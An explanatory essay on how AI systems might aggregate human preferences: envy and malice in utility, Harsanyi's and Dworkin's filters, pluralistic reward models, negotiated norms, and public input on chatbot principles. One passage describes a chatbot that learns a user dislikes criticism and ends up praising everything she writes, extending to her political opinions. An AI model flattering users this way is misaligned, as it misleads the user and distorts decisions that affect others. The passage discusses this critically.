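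Markets can hide relative preferences completely. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in four countries in which nine people each offered a share of a sum of money to a tenth, who could accept only the highest offer. After five or six rounds, competition had pushed the winning offer up to the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this however much the players dislike inequality. A bidder who holds back can't make the result more equal, because someone else will win with a higher offer. A machine that observed only this market would infer that nobody cared what others got.

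Evidence about satisfaction avoids some of these problems. In a study published in 2012, David Card and colleagues told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the typical person in their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, although their income hadn't changed, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. If people lose satisfaction from being behind and gain none from being ahead, comparisons lower the total, and a robot that maximised satisfaction would have a reason to hide the list.

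### Paying to make someone else poorer

Laboratory experiments can test whether people will give up real money to improve their relative position. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to take £8 away from the other player. A purely selfish person would accept any positive offer.

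Fehr and Schmidt combined nine sets of results, covering 875 offers. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 3.8% were below 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern also held for high stakes, including in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth about three months' income.

In their model, a responder who accepts a share $s$ below one half gets $s - \alpha(1 - 2s)$, while rejecting gives 0. The responder should therefore reject any offer below

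$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

The smallest offer a responder will accept is 20% of the sum when $\alpha$, the strength of their dislike of being behind, is one third, and about 31% when it is 0.8, so even a moderate dislike of being behind can explain why responders reject low offers.

A responder may also reject a low offer to punish someone who has treated them badly. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but leave them out to keep their model simple. Money-burning experiments remove the unfair offer. In one published by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald in 2001, participants could pay to destroy other participants' winnings, and most did. Those who did may still have resented how the others came to have more, or expected the others to burn their money too.

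Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 40 articles. The averages were 0.467 for $\alpha$ and 0.331 for $\beta$, both clearly above zero. Estimates of $\alpha$ were higher in games between people than in one person's decisions, as we would expect if some rejections were punishment.

Nunnari and Pozzi found that being behind mattered more than being ahead in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that it always matters at least as much. About 40% of the estimates of $\alpha$ were zero or negative, so they gave no sign of envy. Nunnari and Pozzi also found large differences between individuals.

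A person with the average coefficients would choose the world in the German survey where they earned €4,000 and others earned €6,000. The €2,000 gap would reduce the value of that income by about €930, to €3,070. In the other world, where they would be €1,000 ahead, the equivalent figure is €2,670. More respondents did choose the larger income than the smaller one.

If Ana and Ben both had these average coefficients, each pound of inequality between them would lower their total utility by about 80p. The robot would no longer destroy Ana's money to bring her down to Ben's level, because each pound destroyed would lower the total by a pound and raise it by only about 80p. But it would still take a pound from her if more than about 11p of it reached Ben, as long as he still had less than she did.

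However, the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. Participants in these experiments usually divide money a researcher has just given them, often with a stranger. Fehr and Schmidt could reasonably assume that players compare themselves with everyone else in the game, but they treat the choice of comparison group outside the laboratory as an empirical question. Ana may not mind what a stranger gets but mind a great deal that her brother earns more than she does. Russell points out that people also compare groups, such as nations, political parties and football teams. A robot that knew how much Ana minded being behind would still have to find out whom she was comparing herself with before it could tell whose well-being her feelings would count against.

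## Should envy, pride and malice count?

Once a robot has identified whom Ana envies, it can estimate how much she would gain from Ben's misfortune. Whether to count that gain in the total is a moral question. Suppose 50,000 people would each gain 0.03 from watching a fight in which a gladiator loses 1,000. Their combined gain exceeds his loss by 500, and a large enough crowd could outweigh any loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list antisocial preferences among the challenges of aligning machines with what people want. Harsanyi, whose theorem leads to the weighted sum, thought the sum should exclude the crowd's pleasure.

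### Harsanyi's two filters

Harsanyi gave his reasons in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He starts from "preference autonomy", the principle that only a person's own wants can finally settle what is good or bad for that person. But a person's manifest preferences, the ones their behaviour shows, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Harsanyi therefore includes in the sum only their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind.

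In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he doesn't know that it won't work on his type of pneumonia. If he knew this, he would ask for medicine A, so he truly prefers A. Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe such preferences directly. A machine would have to infer what Ron would choose if he knew this from what he does choose and what he doesn't know.

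Correcting mistakes doesn't remove malice, because Ana can know all the facts, reason carefully and still want Ben to suffer. Harsanyi therefore adds a second filter, which removes preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they are true preferences. He argues that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ana is a reason to give her what she wants, but it can't create a duty to help her hurt Ben out of spite. She remains a member of the moral community, but her hostile preferences don't count.

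### Love and double counting

According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He wanted to ignore all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them amounts to counting some people twice.

Suppose one place is left on a school trip. It is worth 1.5 to an orphan and 1 to another child, whose two parents each gain 0.5 if she goes. The total is higher if the second child goes, 2 against 1.5, because more people love her. If the parents' external preferences are not counted, the orphan gets the place. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, imagines a woman, Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count double. Most people would object to a law that did this, and he argues that counting her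 admirers' wishes would have the same effect.

But ignoring love can produce results that nobody wants. Suppose a mother can pay for either her son's trip or a theatre ticket for herself. The trip is worth 1 to him, and the ticket would give her 1.2 in enjoyment. She cares about him so much that the trip is worth 1.5 to her, so both of them prefer it. A robot that ignores external preferences scores the trip at 1 and the ticket at 1.2, and buys the ticket. A follower of Dworkin could answer that the money is hers, so the robot should spend it as she asks and ignore her love only when dividing things that belong to everybody. That seems right, but it requires the designers to specify who owns what.

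Removing only envy and pride from Russell's formula doesn't cause this problem if people don't otherwise care about one another. Suppose a change raises everyone's utility, with envy and pride included. The person whose own well-being improves least becomes worse off relative to the others, which can only lower that person's utility. Since their utility still rose, their own well-being must have risen, and everyone else's must have risen at least as much. So a robot that ignores envy and pride will still favour the change.

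The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would count concern for others, whether kind or malicious, only when it affects the happiness of the person who feels it. A mother's joy when her son comes home counts, but her wish for him to be happy after her death doesn't. By the same reasoning, a sadist's enjoyment counts too.

Goodin, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, defends "laundering preferences", which means filtering them before adding them up. He appeals partly to second-order desires, since an envious man may wish he weren't envious. People who must defend a proposal in public also tend to drop reasons they would be ashamed to give. Few would ask a council to refuse Ben's extension because it would make his house bigger than theirs. This kind of laundering respects people more than a list of forbidden motives does, but it won't filter out the preferences of a crowd that is openly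 proud of enjoying the gladiator's death.

The table applies the four approaches to four people.

| | Remove hostile preferences | Remove all external preferences | Remove concerns that don't affect happiness | Remove what people disown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sadist who wants Ben hurt | Out | Out | His enjoyment counts | Out only if he is ashamed of it |
| A neighbour who resents Ben's new car | Out | Out | His distress counts | Out if he wouldn't admit to it |
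| An athlete proud of beating her rivals | Unclear | Her medal counts, but not their defeat | Her pride counts | Stays |
| A parent who wants her son to be happy | Stays | Out | Her joy counts, but not the wish itself | Stays |

An athlete who wants to win is the hardest case for excluding antisocial preferences. Sen and Williams presume that Harsanyi didn't mean to exclude every preference whose satisfaction frustrates someone else's, as in a competition. But part of the athlete's enjoyment may come from the others being slower. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences doesn't classify her wish neatly either, since she gets the gold medal herself, but it is worth having only because her rivals didn't get it.

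Some preferences are personal in form but depend on external ones, such as a student's wish to live only among people of his own race because he despises others. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) treats these as a separate category. A robot that saw only which room the student chose would not learn that he chose it out of contempt.

### Does the filter bring in a second moral standard?

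Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. If it is any preference that refers negatively to other people's preferences, then Harsanyi's own objection to envy is antisocial too. They conclude that he is making a simple moral judgement, which no formal rule captures. They also ask where such exclusions would end, since a utilitarian who thinks other moral outlooks are confused could discard every preference that comes from them. Harsanyi knew that he lacked a general test, and he cites the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only legitimate interests, but regrets that Nelson never defined them clearly.

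Heath (1988), in a critique of Harsanyi's theory, quotes his requirement that an impartial observer judge an action by the affected people's own attitudes and wants. Envy is one of those attitudes, so excluding it out of goodwill seems to add a second standard. Harsanyi can answer that goodwill was the reason for counting preferences in the first place. This makes his position consistent, but a robot built on it still needs an account of what goodwill permits, and it can't learn that just by recording what people want.

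Harsanyi cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the opposite view, that a disappointment hurts just as much whatever its source. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that other people are being tortured. He thought this universe would be better if the belief delighted the person than if it distressed them, because a sadist with no one to hurt does no harm. Likewise, a neighbour who lies awake resenting Ben's car loses as much sleep as he would to a barking dog. Sen and Williams add that people may always be dissatisfied with the results of a policy that serves only their corrected preferences, although the appeal of utilitarianism was that it would give them what they want.

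In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring some effects of this kind when the person could decide not to be unhappy. Few people can stop feeling envy by deciding to. A designer could instead count the neighbour's distress as a reason to help him, but not as a reason to take away Ben's car. That seems the most reasonable compromise, though it leaves the neighbour worse off when only taking the car would help.

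### Russell's thumb on the scales

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the term "negative altruism" for preferring that others be worse off. Ana shows negative altruism if she throws away Ben's slice of cake so that he can't have it, whereas taking it because she wants to eat it would be ordinary greed. Citing Harsanyi's argument, Russell writes that designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against such preferences. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, he says more bluntly to "zero out" these preferences, including pride and envy. In Russell's formula, if Ana's utility gives Ben's well-being a negative weight, the robot sets that weight to zero.

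In the book, Russell only raises the possibility of giving pride and envy "little or no weight". He hesitates partly because they are very common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and a child in a flood, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell also thinks that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. A robot that ignored the athlete's pride might plan her training for health and enjoyment and never enter her in a race. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems.

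A retired science-fiction writer who had read the book raised another difficulty in the online discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*. Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, but if designers use ethics to decide which preferences count, behaviour looks like only one source among several. Someone replied that people also have preferences about their preferences, which show in how they act when trying to do right. That reply works for Goodin's approach but not for Harsanyi's, because Harsanyi's filter removes malice whether or not anyone disowns it.

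Setting a weight to zero also requires rescaling the weight that remains. Suppose Ana's utility is $1.6w_A - 0.6w_B$, as in the earlier example of one-sided envy. Deleting the second term leaves $1.6w_A$, so her well-being still counts 1.6 times as much as Ben's. If well-being is again the square root of the robot's hours, she gets 2.56 times as many hours as he does. To remove this advantage, the robot must also reduce the 1.6 to 1. Sen and Williams had warned that keeping a sensible scale after removing antisocial preferences is a substantial mathematical problem.

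The filter can miss envy completely when a person also cares about the one they envy. In the earlier example, Ana's choices couldn't show whether she cared a lot about Ben but envied him, or cared a little and didn't envy him. She has no negative weight for the robot to remove in either case. Without envy and pride, her utility would be $w_A + 0.5w_B$ in the first case and $w_A + 0.07w_B$ in the second. If Ben is selfish, the robot should give him 2.25 times as many hours as Ana in the first case, but only about 1.15 times as many in the second.

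### Envy or a sense of justice?

If Ana turns down £2 out of £10 in an ultimatum game, her motive may be envy or a wish to punish an unjust offer. A robot bargaining for her might ignore envy and take the £2, but it should respect an objection to injustice, or at least ask her about it. It also needs to consider that if others learn it accepts any offer, they will offer her a penny.

Researchers can partly separate the two motives by changing what the other player could have offered. In a 2003 study, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that 44% of people rejected an 8–2 split when the other player could have offered an equal one, but only 18% did when the other player had no alternative. The gap in money was the same, so dislike of being behind can't explain the difference. The 18% who rejected it anyway may have been envious, or may have thought the inequality unfair whoever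 caused it. We could test which by seeing whether they would also pay to correct an unfair split between two strangers, or one in their own favour.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* contrasts punishing people who break social norms with destroying money in money-burning games. In one such game, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's "joy of destruction", players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when there was no risk of retaliation, which looks much more like malice than punishing norm-breakers does.

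A household robot can't run many experiments like these, and everyday behaviour is ambiguous. In Russell's example, a frustrated mother slaps her ten-year-old. He says the robot should usually attribute this to anger and a lack of self-control, not to sadism. Mistaking a legitimate complaint for envy may do more harm. If an underpaid worker objects to a colleague's salary and the robot classes her objection as envy, it discards her complaint. People with less have more reason to make such complaints, so they would suffer most from this mistake.

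Dworkin thought it practically impossible to separate personal from external preferences in a democracy, and proposed individual rights as protection against the external ones. On this approach, it can be wrong to censor pornography even if censorship would make the community better off. Similarly, a designer could forbid the robot to damage Ben's car, however much the neighbour would gain. The robot wouldn't have to measure anyone's malice, but it would need another rule for dividing its hours.

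Spite in people's feedback could also affect a machine's own behaviour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes filtering out human feedback that might select for spite in AI systems. It acknowledges that less spiteful systems might be easier to exploit, but its current assessment is that this doesn't make the proposal harmful overall.

### Changing the contest

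The economist Robert Frank has long argued for taxing competitive spending, which can be done without judging people's motives. He favours a progressive consumption tax, which taxes each household on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with its spending. If the tax leads everyone on a street to build a smaller extension, the same houses will still be the largest.

In the earlier contest over extra shifts, Ana and Ben each gained 2 by working, whatever the other did, but when both worked they each ended up at −1. A tax that costs each of them 2.5 per shift turns the gain into a loss of 0.5, so both rest, end up at 0 and pay no tax. They are better off even if we give rank no weight, because when both work neither is ahead, so the loss of 1 comes entirely from consumption and leisure. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi about envy can therefore still support the tax.

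One objection is that the tax also affects people who aren't competing. Suppose Ana's colleague Dan needs money for rent, so a shift gains him 3 from consumption and loses him 2 in leisure. The tax makes him turn down a shift that would have left him better off by 1. Frank's rising rates reduce this problem by falling mainly on people who spend a lot, but they treat someone who buys a large house to impress the neighbours the same as someone who needs room for six children.

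Critics also object that the tax rewards envy by treating one person's resentment as a harm that another must pay for. Frank's best answer is that much of the harm involves no envy. Where good schools are in expensive districts, parents who only want a decent education for their children still have to outbid one another for houses.

People may also start competing over something that isn't taxed, such as job titles or their children's exam results. And some contests benefit people who aren't competing. If Ana and Ben work their extra shifts in a hospital, a tax that gives them their evenings back may leave patients waiting longer.

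## Does there have to be one objective for everyone?

A tax on extra shifts has to cover both Ana and Ben, because it works only if neither can get ahead of the other. Many decisions don't need a common rule. If Ana asks a chatbot what it thinks of a short story she has written, how blunt its criticism should be matters to hardly anyone but her. But when her town decides how fast driverless cars may pass the primary school, the same limit affects everyone who uses the road.

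Suppose 70% of people want a chatbot to criticise their stories bluntly and 30% want it to be gentle. Suppose also that 70% of a town's residents want a speed limit of 30 miles per hour on a road and 30% want 20. A single reward fitted to everybody's comparisons favours the majority in both cases. The chatbot doesn't have to disappoint the minority, because it could be blunt with some users and gentle with others. But the road can have only one speed limit, so some residents won't get the one they prefer.

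### A reward for each person or group

The obvious alternative is to fit a separate reward to each user's choices. The main difficulty is that a user might rate only 20 answers, far too few to train a reward model from scratch. Developers therefore tend to assume that people differ in only a few ways, such as how much they like bluntness or brevity, and use each user's ratings to place them on those scales. This method can't capture a preference that falls outside the scales, however many answers the user rates.

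Developers can also train one model per group, sorting people by country, age or how they have rated answers before. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that what someone wants depends on context. For example, Ana may like blunt criticism of her fiction and gentle criticism of her singing. Small groups may also provide too little data to train on.

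Either method works for the short story but not for the road. If every car drove at its owner's preferred speed, about 70% of them would pass the school at 30. Parents who set their own cars to 20 would gain very little, because other people's cars endanger their children. People without a car would have no say in how fast cars pass the school.

### Reproducing the disagreement

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models without sorting people into groups, and give each model a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. In the short story example, where 70% of people prefer the blunt answer, the set could be a model that favours blunt answers with a weight of 0.7 and one that favours gentle answers with a weight of 0.3. The error on a pair is the squared difference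 between the total weight and the share of people. The error here is zero for the set of two, and 0.3² = 0.09 for a single model that always picks the majority's answer.

The same approach works for the earlier example in which 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A single Bradley–Terry reward wrongly predicted that most people prefer B to A. Two reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce all three majorities exactly.

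A few reward functions can represent a very large population. Suppose we draw $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first of two responses, the expected squared error in estimating that share is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 reward functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical gap of ten percentage points between the estimated and actual shares, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

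Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect set of models, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. They build an approximate set one model at a time. They fit the first model to the share of votes each response received, train each later model on the remaining error, and readjust the weights each time.

They tried this on four datasets in which several raters had judged each pair, though in one dataset the raters were other models. On new prompts, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it had to pick one winner per pair. The gains tapered off at around six models. This comparison favours the method, because an ordinary reward model also predicts percentages and so doesn't have to pick one winner. But a chatbot trained to get the highest reward from an ordinary reward model would still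 give everyone the majority's answer.

Matching every pair doesn't guarantee that the set contains people's real favourites. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second, yet a set trained on pairwise comparisons from either population could reproduce the other's rankings. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and say developers would have to ask people to compare more than two responses at a time.

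In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a response's chance of appearing to be roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's choice, and a few people changing their minds would reverse the result. A random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives their favourite, would produce exact proportions. But it requires knowing everyone's favourite, which comparisons of pairs don't always reveal.

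They do limit these shares, though. People who rank a response first prefer it to every other response, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the 60–40 example, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. When every pair splits evenly, each limit is 50% and many different sets of shares fit.

A chatbot with several reward models can show Ana several reviews, merge them into one, let her choose a reviewer, or pick one for her at random according to the weights. Letting her choose is clearly best for the short story. On the road, picking a speed at random for each driver would produce a mixture that nobody voted for and that may be more dangerous than either speed alone. The town could instead draw one limit for everybody each month, which would give the minority its 20 miles per hour for three or four months of the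 year. That shares out the benefit, but pedestrians need to know what to expect before they step off the kerb, so a permanent limit of 25 would probably be better.

### When a private choice isn't private

A chatbot that learns that Ana dislikes criticism may end up praising everything she writes. She rates every answer highly and never finds out that her endings don't work. If it praises her political opinions too, it affects other people through her vote. Halpern and colleagues give such echo chambers as one reason to keep the number of reward models small. Using fewer models limits how closely a system can follow each user, but someone who always picks the gentlest reviewer will still hear only praise. A personal assistant can also change what its user wants, so matching her preferences doesn't prove that it has served her well.

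Serving one person's preferences can harm other people more directly. Ana might ask for a story in which Ben is recognisable and steals from his employer, and then post it online. Her reward model can give the story a high score because it was fitted to her choices, not his. Some rule from outside her preferences has to limit what the chatbot will do for her.

A rule against anything unusual would be too broad. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population with a limited loss of accuracy. But on a question that splits people 95% to 5%, a reward model that represents the minority disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time, while one that represents the majority does so 5% of the time. A filter based on disagreement would remove the minority's model whether those people enjoy cruelty or don't eat meat.

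### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a complete record of everyone's preferences would be the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. Ana may want praise tonight because she is tired, but she values writing well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators often describe what a good assistant would do, rather than what they want in their own lives, because developers ask them whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless. RLHF therefore already teaches a standard for a role, although researchers describe it as matching preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather set that standard openly. They suggest that a good assistant knows it may be wrong about what someone wants. If a person is torn between two careers that are hard to compare,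 it helps them make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It may also refuse to harm others. This fits the short story, since a good editor is honest but chooses a tone that the writer can bear.

This view explains why treating every answer as a vote about welfare can go wrong. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but they might also think that authors should be able to refuse. Or suppose most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope and mark it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most affected by such material, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare could accept this too, because it treats answers as evidence of harm rather than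 as votes.

They propose that machines that affect many people follow norms, which those people would negotiate for each kind of system. Driverless cars would follow the rules of the road, and nobody would have to rank every possible future of the town. They consider this more realistic than a machine that maximises everyone's preferences, because developers answer to investors and governments and have no incentive to build one. Such a machine would also concentrate enormous power.

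Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that disagreement matters little when a system hardly affects anyone other than its user, since each person can use their own. When the effects on others are large, they hope that the parties will at least settle on minimum safety standards, and they suggest that machines could follow norms that people *would* agree to. But someone then has to predict what people would agree to, and that depends on what happens if they don't agree. For example, if cars can do 30 until the town decides otherwise, drivers can hold out for a limit close to 30, but if cars have to stay off the road until the town decides, parents are in the stronger position.

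### Fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because reasonable people would still disagree about which theory is true. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that two popular targets for AI, following a user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", don't give enough guidance when several parties are involved. For example, requiring a car to be helpful to its passenger and harmless to pedestrians doesn't settle how fast it should go. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that machines should follow whatever principles come out of fair processes, and that these principles can differ between contexts.

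One candidate for a fair process is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. Players harvested trees in groups, some from much better positions than others, and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or raise the group's total. Those who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often, and were more likely to stand by their choice afterwards. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

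The result suggests that a veil makes people less partial, though sharing out the harvest in a game is much easier than weighing safety against time. On the road, someone behind the veil might turn out to be a commuter or a six-year-old, so many people would probably choose a lower speed than they would as drivers, but they would still have to decide on a specific speed.

### Agreed norms still trade interests off

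Defenders of aggregation can support this point with an example. Driving a mile takes one minute longer at 20 miles per hour than at 30. Suppose cars make 6,000 trips a day along a mile of road in a town, and lowering the limit from 30 to 20 prevents one serious injury every two years. The lower limit then adds 73,000 hours of travelling time for each injury prevented. A norm such as "drive safely near schools" doesn't settle whether that is worth it, but any limit the town picks implies an answer.

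To justify any speed limit above walking pace, the town has to take the number of drivers into account. If it compared individual complaints instead of totals, a speed limit of 20 would win however many drivers there were, because nobody's lost minute is as bad as a child's broken leg. The same comparison would then favour 15, which takes one more minute, and then 12 and 10, as long as each step prevented some injury.

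AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* shows that fair procedures face the same problem. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A child's claim to cross the road safely is stronger than a driver's claim to save a minute, so giving each of them one vote may be unfair. Somebody must judge how much stronger the child's claim is, which requires comparing people.

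These are good arguments against the idea that norms make trade-offs unnecessary, but they don't show that a machine needs one scale for everything. A town can settle on a 20 mph speed limit after a debate that both sides consider fair, and drivers and parents may accept the result for different reasons without agreeing on what a minute of travel time is worth. Gabriel argues that AI used where norms of justice apply must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A limit calculated from people's shopping and clicks would be hard to justify to the parents, even if it favoured them.

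### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Harsanyi had the same motive for using true preferences, but he added them up. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to look for agreement instead, and to require more agreement for acting than for holding back.

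The proposal is most attractive when disagreement comes from ignorance. Some people who want cars to do 30 may not know how much worse an impact at that speed is, and the 70% majority might become a minority if they did. But two people can know every fact about the road and still disagree about how much delay to accept to prevent one injury. The order in which the machine supplied information could also matter, because someone who first read a thousand arguments for liberty might understand later arguments for safety differently.

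If idealised people disagree, Yudkowsky's machine would do nothing. That works when inaction is harmless, but the cars have to travel at some speed even while people disagree. In Ana's case, it is hard to know how far to idealise. An idealised Ana might want harsh criticism of her story, while the real Ana is asking for encouragement and may never write again without it.

### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask the public how machines should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that it learns to judge its own answers by. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 statements to an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Software sorted the participants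 into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported.

About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each. People who used the models found them about equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less bias in a standard test covering nine social categories. This was an achievement, because ordinary people's votes changed how a model behaved. However, favouring statements with support in both groups leaves out much of what divides people. The method could easily produce a widely supported rule such as "be honest about a user's work", but not a speed limit, because people disagree about what the limit should be.

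In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of disagreement within groups. They tested the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with more than 5,700 participants in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions. One language model drafted statements for the group, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members criticised the winning statement and the machine revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

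That is a modest gain, but the members achieved it without any discussion. They sent their opinions and criticisms privately to the machine and saw only the statements it wrote for the group. The machine still combines rankings by a voting rule, so the revisions only changed what it combined. A town could use something similar to draft a policy for the school road, but it would be a clumsy way to choose the tone of a book review.

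In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to sensitive questions. It compared the rankings with its written rules for its models, found that they mostly agreed and changed some of the rules where they didn't. *What ought AI do?* criticises such "collective alignment" for treating what a machine ought to do as an external ideal that developers first find and then build in. A plainer objection is that OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept, so the participants could only give advice.

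*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends focusing less on how people can take part in training and more on how those affected can hold AI to account. Its model is unelected decision-makers, such as public health officials and car designers. People accept their decisions because elected bodies oversee the rules they work under, and because they can give reasons that others can challenge. This approach suits the road much better than a survey does. A parent whose child is hurt there needs someone to explain the speed limit and a way to get it changed, and would take little comfort from a past survey in which 1,000 people ranked some answers.

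Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish democratic approaches, in which the affected people decide what AI is aligned with, from "epistocratic" ones, which defer to experts on moral questions. An engineer can tell the town how often a car will hit someone at each speed, but it is much harder to say who would be an expert on what a minute of everybody's time is worth.

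### Who counts before anyone votes

Seth Baum argued in a paper on social choice and AI that society has no single overall view for a machine to discover. The machine's designers first have to decide whose views count, then how to measure those views and how to combine them. They can't leave this to the machine, because it would need to know whom to ask before it could ask people who should count.

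The result can depend on whose preferences the designers count. The pupils cross the road twice a day but have no vote in the town. If the designers count only adults, the result is 30. If there are 10,000 adults and the designers also count 6,000 children, all of whom would choose 20, there are 9,000 votes for 20 and 7,000 for 30. But few six-year-olds have an opinion about speed limits, so someone has to decide how to measure what they want. Their parents could vote for them, though parents would then have extra votes on everything else too. The designers could estimate what the children will think as adults, but many of them will be drivers by then and may prefer 30.

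Future people raise the same questions on a larger scale. Suppose the town wants its machine to decide whether to demolish the medieval centre for a wider road. Over the next few centuries, 40,000 more people may live there. With equal weights, they would outvote the 10,000 adults alive now by four to one. Nobody can ask them, so whoever estimates their preferences would in effect cast 40,000 votes. Their preferences will also depend on the decision, since people who grow up with a wide road and no old town may not miss it. If the designers leave future people out, the machine will weigh a small convenience today without counting the loss to everyone who lives there over the following centuries.

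Protection may suit children and future residents better than votes. The town could cap the risk to any pupil before the adults choose a speed, and could bar the machine from destroying anything that later residents couldn't rebuild. The town wouldn't have to guess what a six-year-old or someone born in 2150 would prefer. The people alive now would still choose the limits, and would have to keep to them even when a faster road looked attractive.
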